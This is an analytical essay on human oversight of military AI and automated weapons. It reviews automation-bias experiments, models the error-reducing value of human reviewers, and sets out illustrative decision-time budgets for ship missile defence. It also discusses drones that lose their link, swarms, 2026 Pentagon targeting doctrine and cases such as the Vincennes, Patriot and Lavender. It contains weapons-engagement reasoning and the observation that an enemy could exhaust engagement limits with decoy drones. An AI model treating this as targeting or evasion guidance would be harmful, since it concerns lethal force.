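Senior people are somewhat better at resisting a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82% to 46%. *The Influence of Large Language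 Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with about 20 radiology residents, also found that more senior training was strongly protective, but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect.

Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the others used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Among the nine studies that found the bias, those that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of it.

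*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had access to the chatbot from those of colleagues who worked without it. This suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments, since copying should have made their notes look different. However, the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot completely.

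Professionals also show the automation bias found in the student and online experiments. Radiologists show it, and Skitka reports that it persisted in a NASA simulation with two-pilot crews. But the percentages from the student and online experiments don't carry over to trained military crews. These crews are better at their tasks than students and have far more at stake, which should reduce deference. They also work under orders, with other duties, on machines that may have been right for months, which could increase it.

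Experimenters also have to include many machine errors to have something to measure. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a working system in which the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. When errors are that rare, people have much more opportunity to learn to trust the machine.

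### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct output from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The physicians who adopted only 34% of the correct answers that lacked a supporting citation often kept a wrong answer instead. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to the language model GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a study of endocrinology cases, some physicians followed wrong suggestions while others failed to adopt correct ones.

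Overriding a machine's correct output can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

More suspicious operators catch more of the machine's errors but also overturn more of its correct outputs. Making operators more suspicious is therefore not enough, and we have to count both effects to find out whether it is worthwhile.

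### What a check is worth

Suppose that a machine gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors, so *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs are still wrong after the review. The reviewer also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. These make up 1 − *e* of the total, so the reviewer adds new errors of (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore:

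*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Human review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overturns, and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns. This assumes that overturning a wrong output produces the right one, as it does when the only choice is between striking and not striking.

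In a hypothetical example, a machine proposes 2,000 targets, of which 1,800 are correct and 200 (10%) are wrong. An attentive reviewer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct proposals. That leaves 80 of the machine's errors and adds 36 new ones, for a total of 116 errors (5.8%). A hurried reviewer catches 10% of the errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of the correct proposals. That leaves 180 errors and adds 9, for a total of 189 (9.45%).

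The attentive reviewer removed 42% of the errors, while the hurried one removed 5.5%. Both approved or refused every proposal, so both satisfy a rule that requires a human in the loop, even though the hurried reviewer had little real control.

The formula treats every error as equally bad, which is rarely true of weapons. If each approved proposal leads to a strike, the attentive reviewer reduces the number of wrongful strikes from 200 to 80 but lets 36 genuine targets go. Most people would consider that a bigger improvement than the overall error rate suggests. The difference between the two kinds of error matters even more when the machine is more accurate. At the pathology system's error rate of 2.3%, the attentive reviewer would raise the overall error rate to 2.9% but prevent more than half of the wrongful strikes.

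The formula also leaves out anything the machine did not propose. Someone who reviews only the proposed targets will not catch any that the machine missed, however carefully they work.

We can get rough values of *d* from the experiments by taking the share of wrong outputs that people did not go along with.

| Who was checking | What the machine got wrong | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the flight simulator (Skitka) | The aid failed to announce an event | 59% |
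| The same students | The aid gave a wrong instruction | 35% |
| Least experienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Wrong mammogram category | 20% |
| Most experienced radiologists | Wrong mammogram category | 46% |
| Physicians who had been right unaided (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) | Wrong answer with a supporting citation | 35% |
| The same group | Wrong answer without one | 92% |

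The hurried reviewer's 10% is below all of these. But none of these people worked as fast as an operator who approves a target every two seconds, and the physicians' figures exclude the questions they would have got wrong anyway. Whether people catch a fifth or nine-tenths of a machine's errors seems to depend heavily on how the machine presents them and on what other information people have.

### Remedies

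A popular proposal is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This has some support, since physicians in the endocrinology study were more susceptible to wrong suggestions when they saw them early. But everyone in Holbrook's experiments answered first, and most still deferred to the robot when its answer differed from theirs. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may not matter much for average performance. Judging first does ensure that a person has looked at the target, and it creates a record of every disagreement. A commander could use that record to require a further look whenever operator and machine differ, instead of leaving the operator to choose between the two judgments under pressure.

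The evidence is stronger for giving people independent information, provided they can see it easily. The students in the simulator had perfect gauges on the same screen and still followed the aid, but the bias disappeared in the written scenarios that put both sources side by side. Real operators will rarely have such clear information, because nobody can tell them that today's video feed is 99% reliable. Still, putting the video next to the software's label should help more than leaving it a few clicks away.

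A machine's explanation is a poor substitute for an independent check, because it comes from the same source as the answer. *AI Consilium* cites Jabbour and colleagues, who found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Training can help if it covers how people fail. In another experiment, Skitka varied the instructions, the crew size and the display for 144 students. Those with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions reduced this only to 3.31, and putting the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. Students who had learned specifically about errors of omission and commission followed 2.59. That small amount of teaching raises *d* in the formula from 36% to 57%. However, it didn't reduce errors of omission.

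People may check a machine's output more carefully if they experience its failures during training than if they are only told about them. In an experiment with only 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had experienced failures during training checked the machine's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

Another way to keep people alert is to plant errors in the work they check. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans to test screeners. This makes sense because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. But spotting a gun in a suitcase differs from overruling a machine, and there is much less direct evidence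 that planted errors make people defer less to a machine's advice. Planted errors would also let commanders measure *d*, which would be hard to do with real errors if those are rare. In a live weapon system, engineers would have to make sure that approving a planted target could never launch anything.

In the illustrative case, two attentive reviewers working independently, either of whom could veto a target, would together catch 84% of the errors. They would also overturn about 4% of the correct proposals, so adding the second reviewer would lower the overall error rate only from 0.058 to 0.052, though wrongful strikes would fall from 80 to 32. Two hurried reviewers would still leave an error rate of about 0.09, much worse than one attentive reviewer alone.

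In practice, two people at the same screen aren't independent. In Skitka's experiment, the 48 two-person crews made about as many errors of both kinds as the 48 people who worked alone. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the experiment may be a realistic test of a busy second person, but it wasn't a fair test of one whose only job is to check.

Evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable reduces their errors when they use automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that telling professional airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. In a later experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that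 making people accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance reduced errors. Perhaps professional pilots already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them feel. If so, naming a responsible officer may not make that officer more likely to prevent a wrongful strike, though it will help to assign blame afterward.

Limits on workload address divided attention directly. Parasuraman's results suggest that operators should have no other task while they are checking. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined difficulty with time pressure, and people with a poor view of an aircraft had good reason to take advice, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was undue deference. A limit on how many targets one person may review in an hour would be easy to write into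 a rule and audit. But it would slow attacks or require more reviewers, and armed forces adopt this software largely to strike more targets, faster, with fewer people.

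## What can a person decide when the machine acts in seconds?

A limit on how many targets one person may review in an hour assumes that the reviewer has an hour. People who plan air strikes often have that long because the attacker chooses when to strike, but a ship's crew facing a missile has only seconds. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many.

### A time budget for a ship

A ship's radar can't see past the curve of the earth, so a missile skimming the waves stays hidden until it is quite close. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives a formula for the distance at which it appears. If the radar is *h*₁ metres above the sea and the missile is *h*₂ metres above it, the radar horizon in kilometres is:

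4.124 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

A radar 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from at most about 28 km away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 800 metres a second, it takes 35 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding, because other steps take some of it. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any particular ship.

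| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 35 s |
| Last 1.5 km, too close to intercept | −5 s | −2 s |
| Launching an interceptor and flying it 1.5 km | −5 s | −5 s |
| Forming a track | −4 s | −4 s |
| Identifying the object | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 68 s | 14 s |

The 1.5 km is the minimum range Smith gives for the Evolved Sea Sparrow, a short-range defensive missile. Forming a track means confirming that a series of radar echoes comes from one moving object. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne wrote that this took several seconds and that better radars would cut it to less than one second. The ten seconds for identification are a guess.

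These remainders are calculated for a single shot. Suppose that interceptors take 3.5 seconds to get going and then average 1,000 metres a second, and that the crew needs ten seconds after a miss to see the result and fire again, as Smith assumes. To leave time for a second shot at the slower missile, someone has to decide on the first within 49 seconds. For the faster one, the first interceptor would have to launch within a second of the missile crossing the horizon, before the radar had formed a track. Under these assumptions, the ship gets only one interceptor shot at the faster missile even if no person takes part.

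Attackers can also make several missiles arrive together, and Ousborne describes French and Swedish manufacturers advertising missiles that do this. If one person judges the missiles in turn, a raid of four leaves 17 seconds for each at the slower speed and about 3 seconds at the faster. With eight missiles, those times fall to 9 seconds and 2 seconds. The ship's equipment may reduce the time further. Many defensive missiles home in on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship holds on the target, and a ship has only a few beams. If a ship with two beams faces four fast missiles, it must launch the first pair of interceptors early enough to free the beams for the second pair, which cuts the time to decide on the first pair from 14 seconds to about 5.

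More distant sensors would give the fleet much more time. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the missile from 235 km away, which would give the fleet nearly five minutes against the faster missile and 13 against the slower. How much time the fleet has therefore depends partly on what the navy buys and whether it sends ships out alone.

### Ten seconds for a veto

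The remainders in the table apply to a human in the loop, who can wait until the last safe moment to approve a launch. A human on the loop may have less time. If a system in automatic mode fires as soon as it has identified the target, the supervisor has only the ten seconds between the track appearing on the screen and the launch, at either missile speed. The crew may get another 10 to 20 seconds if it can destroy the interceptor in flight. Designers could also give the supervisor longer by delaying the launch. With the figures above, the system could wait up to 49 seconds after identification and still have time for a second shot at the slower missile, but a delay of more than 14 seconds would lose its only shot at the faster one.

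If the system doesn't wait, the supervisor has ten seconds to notice the track, identify it without relying on the system's label, conclude that the system is wrong, and press a button.

Most published timings of people taking over from automation come from studies of driving. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average, though the averages in different studies and conditions ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers in these studies typically get an alarm and can see the obstacle through the windscreen. A supervisor who ought to veto a launch gets no alarm, because the system has detected no problem, and can't see the target. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues found that drivers with five seconds' warning reacted faster than drivers with seven, but generally made worse decisions.

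An operator with ten seconds probably has time to press a button, but often not enough to find out whether they should. Calling an unknown aircraft on the radio and waiting for an answer could easily take 20 seconds. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, argues that short decision windows and automation bias turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". The timings mostly support this for a ship facing fast missiles.

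But the targets that leave the least time to decide are also the easiest to identify. No airliner flies at 800 metres a second, let alone five metres above the sea. A helicopter flying 50 metres up at 70 metres a second would take more than eleven minutes to arrive from the radar horizon, so the speed of missiles does not justify letting the system fire at helicopters without human approval.

### How existing systems divide the work

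Navies reached this conclusion about supervision long ago. The Sea Sparrow, a ship-defence missile that entered service in the 1970s, has automatic fire control and a crew "only to intervene in automatic process", according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).

The Phalanx gun fires at such short range that an operator has even less time to veto an engagement. Naval Technology puts its firing range at about 3.5 km and Smith at 1.5 km. Even at the longer range, the slower missile is 12 seconds from the ship and the faster one is 4, so the useful choice is whether to have the gun in automatic mode at all.

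Patriot, the US Army's main system against aircraft and missiles, offers a similar choice between a semi-automatic mode, with an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with an operator on the loop. The Army treated that choice as more important after Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, allows finer distinctions. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how a crew writes "doctrine statements", which are rules for how the system handles tracks with particular characteristics, such as speed, height and direction. The crew can set the system to only alert them to some tracks and to fire automatically at others. Ousborne expected this approach to spread because crews near land get little warning and must also deal with airliners and merchant ships. Operators would manage the weapons through "preestablished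 doctrine" instead of reacting to each threat in real time.

Ousborne also points out that a ship can respond in stages. A crew that detects an enemy targeting radar can launch decoys without committing itself to anything further, and wait for an actual missile before taking the "essentially irrevocable" step of firing. A system could launch decoys automatically at the first sign of trouble, with little harm if it was wrong, and leave a person the remaining time to decide whether to fire.

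### Deciding before the machine is switched on

The best reply to the problem of speed is that judgment can move earlier. Before activating the system, the captain can fix what it may do. An order might contain these limits:

- Target type: objects below 30 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and heading for the ship.
- Area: the north-eastern sector, out to 20 km.
- Duration: four hours.
- Number of engagements: six, after which the system waits for approval.
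- Abort conditions: stop if the object identifies itself as friendly, or if the ship comes within 50 km of a civilian air route.

This order can prevent mistakes that a supervisor would miss. The helicopter with a broken transponder in the earlier example is too slow to meet the first condition, so the Phalanx wouldn't fire at it, and nobody would have to notice anything within ten seconds. The captain also had time to consult charts, lawyers and the crew's test results while writing the order.

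The limit on engagements caps the damage if the captain has misunderstood the situation but, unlike the rest, doesn't make a shot more accurate. A limit of six is reasonable against a small raid but dangerous against a large one, because the system would stop and wait for approval while more missiles arrived. A captain could set the limit higher for objects moving at 800 metres a second, which are very unlikely to be anything but missiles.

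A captain who decides in advance in this way is exercising real judgment when he or she can predict what the system will encounter and how it will respond. Such predictions are easiest when the surroundings are stable, the targets are hard to mistake for anything else, and the system operates only briefly, as in defense against supersonic missiles over open ocean.

### When an advance decision goes stale

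In the earlier example, patrol aircraft found only one ship in a square of open sea, and the commander then launched a weapon to attack any warship it found there. Suppose a civilian vessel enters that square once every 20 hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one has entered after *t* hours, making the commander's information wrong, is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/20), which is about 3% after forty minutes and 33% after eight hours. A commander who knows the local traffic can use this formula to choose a time limit for the weapon, but it doesn't hold when arrivals aren't random, as with scheduled ferries or an evacuation.

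Conditions other than the presence of civilians can also change. The two sides might agree to a ceasefire, or an enemy crew might surrender. An abort condition covers such events only if someone anticipated them and the weapon can detect them or receive a message about them.

The enemy may also try to make the prediction fail. ARI warns that opponents will corrupt the data a system learns from and feed it misleading signals, making reliance on autonomy a weakness they can exploit. An opponent who works out the captain's order could send cheap drones that match its criteria, use up the six engagements, and then send the missiles. Keeping the order secret and changing it daily would help.

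ARI argues that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong answers in another, and that operators can't reliably spot this in real time. Testers can look for such failures beforehand if the software stays fixed. But if it keeps adjusting what it counts as a target after activation, the system operating by the afternoon is no longer the one the captain approved. A rule could forbid learning during missions and allow it between them, with new tests each time.

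### Drones that lose their link

Radio jamming in Ukraine has made this a practical question for small drones. A drone that needs its operator's approval becomes useless when the enemy jams the link, and jamming is usually strongest near the target.

Engineers respond to lost signals by letting the drone finish the attack by itself. According to Tan, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a chosen target after losing contact, though operators mostly flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its course after losing its signal, identify and rank targets with its own camera, and detonate on impact.

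How much human judgment remains depends on what the operator had decided before the link failed. If a drone flying at 30 metres a second loses contact 600 metres from a tank its operator has picked, it will hit the tank 20 seconds later. A person has judged this target on fresh evidence, and the drone is only carrying out the decision. Something could still change in those 20 seconds, such as the crew surrendering, but the same is true while an artillery shell is in flight.

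The case is very different if the drone loses contact 20 minutes before it reaches the area and then looks for a target. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly do this. Tan reports that it can perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, and cites Ukrainian intelligence, which describes it as autonomous. The evidence from 2026 is no more certain. It includes the Ukrainian developer's claim about its drones and the case of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, both described earlier.

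A rule for lost links could require the drone to abort, let it continue to the target its operator chose, or let it search for a new one. If every drone had to abort, the enemy could defend itself easily by cutting the link, so armies are unlikely to accept that rule. Letting the drone continue to the chosen target preserves most of the operator's judgment, particularly if it breaks off when it can no longer match what it sees to that target. The 2012 version of the American directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they wouldn't select new targets if they lost communications.

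The third option is acceptable only if a commander has already made the kind of decision an autonomous weapon needs, setting limits on area, time and target type. An operator who expected to approve the target on screen probably hasn't made that decision. In that case, an enemy action switches the drone from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight without any person having decided that it should.

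### Swarms

Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, make both kinds of judgment harder at once. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm against "a particular formation of enemy tanks" that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. Tan finds it unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and who would be responsible if it then broke the law of war.

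It probably shouldn't, at least without a new decision. If the tanks move at roughly 30 km an hour, after 20 minutes each could be anywhere within 10 km of where the aircraft saw it. That is an area of 314 square kilometres, compared with about 20 after five minutes. Because the area grows with the square of the delay, the commander soon knows little more than that there are tanks in the district. The swarm may find other tanks there, including captured vehicles or ones from the commander's own side.

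Requiring a person to approve each target could restore human judgment, but only if the requests don't all arrive at once. Anduril, an American arms company, markets teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". Its Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision to engage. That may work well with one drone, but if 40 drones each find a possible target within the same two minutes, the operator has an average of three seconds per decision.

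Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested this sort of work in 2007 with people who redirected simulated missiles in flight. The participants' performance fell noticeably once the tasks occupied more than about 70% of their time. An army could keep its operators' workload below such a threshold by adding operators or by making the drones attack in smaller groups. It could also let the drones divide approved targets among themselves, since assigning a drone to each tank matters much less than deciding whether the tank should be hit at all.

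### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has started to plan for targeting that would go beyond these arrangements. Its joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The document isn't public, but Bloomberg reporters reviewed it, and NDTV published their account. The Pentagon writes in it that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

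This passage is in a new chapter on the future of targeting. The previous November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) had changed their procedures for writing doctrine to provide for a "futures chapter". The statement is therefore better read as a forecast than as permission, and the directive on autonomy in weapons still applies. But forecasts in doctrine matter because officers and contractors use them to decide what to train for and build.

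The same document says commanders must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for following the law of war. An appendix warns that automation doesn't replace human thinking. The Pentagon acknowledges that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the document doesn't provide them.

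The Pentagon values AI partly because it can analyse intelligence at a speed and scale "far exceeding human capacity", so people can't check all of its output. Oversight could mean checking a sample, checking the riskiest cases, or deciding in advance what the system may do, and a commander needs to know which. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

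Much of the speed in targeting is also a choice. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Both could be true, but whether the final decision improves depends on how commanders use the hours they save. They could give the person who decides more time, or they could attack more targets.

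Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also describe an exercise in which 20 people using the Maven targeting system did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Not all of those 2,000 were judging targets. But if the number of targets stays the same, each person is responsible for a hundred times as much work on average, and some of the people who left could have noticed a mistake.

AI could also improve the checks. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope AI will automatically compare targets with public maps and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. Because the comparisons would be fast, people could spend their time on the cases that need careful attention.

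### Does the side that keeps a human in the loop lose?

The doctrine relies on the familiar argument that if one side waits for people to decide and the other doesn't, the faster side shoots first and wins, so every side has to remove people from the decision. Companies that sell the technology have made versions of this argument. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* urges the Pentagon to rethink "the balance between human judgment and machine speed at every echelon", a change that would presumably be profitable for the company.

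The argument is strong for the ship facing eight missiles. A navy that insisted on separate approval for each would lose ships to one that didn't. The argument gets weaker as the rest of the process gets longer. Suppose a drone spots a mobile rocket launcher, staff take two minutes to check and pass on the data, and a weapon takes ten minutes to arrive. A one-minute review by a person lengthens the process from 12 minutes to 13. Software that cut the staff work to five seconds would save nearly twice as much time as removing the reviewer.

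A minute's delay can still matter if the launcher moves away in the thirteenth minute. But the minute saved by skipping review has to be weighed against the errors a reviewer would catch, and a side gains nothing by firing first at a decoy. The competitive argument for speed usually assumes that the machine's decisions are as good as the human decisions they replace.

Armed forces also compete on cost, not only on speed of decision. Vincent quotes the approved mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which mentions scalable and cost-effective uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy has to spend more than you do. Cheap drones can do that even if a person selects every target. But they create indirect pressure toward autonomy, because an army that buys ten times as many drones is unlikely to hire ten times as many operators.

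Speed can also start or widen a war that nobody wants. Two fleets near each other in a crisis might each have orders to return fire automatically. If one fleet's system mistakes a surveillance drone for a missile and shoots at it, the other fleet's system may treat the shot as an attack and fire at the ship it came from. If each response takes five seconds, six responses happen within half a minute, before either commander has understood the first. If each needed a two-minute human decision, the same sequence would take twelve minutes, and somebody could stop it or call the other side. The exchange could escalate even if every automatic response stayed within the limits its own commander set, because neither commander knew the other's limits.

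Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators then introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares, but two hostile navies have no equivalent of an exchange that can impose a pause on both of them.

There is little direct evidence about war. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation published in 2020, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. One game with invented forces can show that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

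Automatic defences can also calm a crisis. A captain who trusts the ship to stop incoming missiles has less reason to attack first than one who needs 68 seconds to respond and may get 14. The danger comes mainly from systems that retaliate automatically. A navy can let a ship shoot down missiles automatically and still require a person to decide whether to attack whoever launched them, because sinking the launcher does not stop a missile already in flight. That decision can usually wait a few minutes, unless the launcher is about to fire again.

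## What happened to human judgment in actual operations?

Evidence from real operations is scarcer than laboratory evidence, and much of it comes from anonymous officials or inquiries that governments haven't published in full. But we know enough about four cases to compare them. Two involve air defence crews who had minutes or less to decide, and two involve software that helped armies build long lists of targets.

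### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and Iranian fighters used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the plane and killed all 290 people aboard.

According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported a military aircraft descending, as it might in an attack.

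The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were already in a gun battle, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before. One operator had picked up a military transponder code, which may have come from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crew sent radio warnings and got no answer, and the captain held his fire until the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away. Navy investigators later suggested that under stress the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

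The failure was therefore mainly human, though the equipment contributed. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, cites the Vincennes as a case of flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. The ship's displays partly support that view. They showed altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings during a battle.

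But David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat, partly because nobody had detected a fighter's radar coming from it. He didn't intervene before the Vincennes fired.

The captain and crew of the Vincennes exercised judgment but got it wrong. The captain had real control, in that he could have held his fire and presumably would have if he had believed the aircraft was an airliner.

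### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews operating the US Army's Patriot air defence system trusted the system when it was wrong. One battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both airmen. Another shot down a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The battery that hit the Tornado had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed it was coming for them. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, gave no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they approved the launch. They would also have struggled to consult anyone else. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the British Ministry of Defence's finding that the battery's communications suite was still in transit.

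The crew that hit the F-18 may never have decided to fire. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes a battery that had apparently detected a ballistic missile and received an order to bring its launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were available. If that account is right, a person made a decision without realising that it would lead directly to the launch.

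The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, and its figures show why the system's classifications deserved more suspicion. Brookings reports that the first 30 days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so more than four in five alarms would have been false. The real odds were less extreme because many of those aircraft never flew near a Patriot battery, but a crew that had trained mostly on incoming missiles would still have greatly overestimated the chance that an alarm was real.

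According to Kahn and colleagues, the Board found that several failures had coincided, "some human and some machine". The Board judged Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, likewise attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

### Two services with similar machines

Patriot and Aegis offer much the same choice between automatic and human-approved firing, but Kahn and colleagues describe how differently the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis.

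The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that crews have very little time once the system has classified something as a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training relied on "rote drills" instead of high-level judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. One researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

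The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can encourage or reduce automation bias through its rules and training, but that neither approach is safe from disaster. This seems right, though the comparison doesn't show which approach is safer, because it involves one mistaken shootdown by the Navy and two by the Army, 15 years later and in very different airspace. The manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned.

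But the same manual also required sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct transponder reply came. A sailor who distrusted the machine and followed that rule instead could still have shot down the Tornado, because its transponder was silent.

### Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an account by the journalist Yuval Abraham of an Israeli system called Lavender. It cited six unnamed intelligence officers, who alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases. Officers reportedly spent around 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, often just to confirm that the person was a man, and didn't have to examine the raw intelligence.

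The Israeli military denies most of this. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional discussion site, the military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The military called the figures "baseless in fact". It has also said that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

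Both sides agree that the system exists and that intelligence staff use it. The review times, the error rate and the number of people marked are allegations, and nobody has published the records that would confirm or refute them.

If the allegations are true, the reviews were nominal. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Checking that the target was a man would catch cases where the system had marked a woman, but not a man who shared a militant's name or a policeman whose phone use resembled a militant's. The officers reported both kinds of error. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not everyone on the list was attacked.

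If the military's account is true, the 20 seconds might matter much less, because an analyst would already have established who the target was. The crucial disagreement is over whether anyone had established this before the officer saw the name.

The Cove argues that, whatever the exact numbers, the procedure was either inadequate, as the officers allege, or adequate but so poorly documented that no outsider can confirm it. That is a fair criticism of the institution, but the difference between 20 seconds and 200 could matter a great deal to someone on the list, since 200 seconds is enough to look at a second source.

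### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The pace later fell. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

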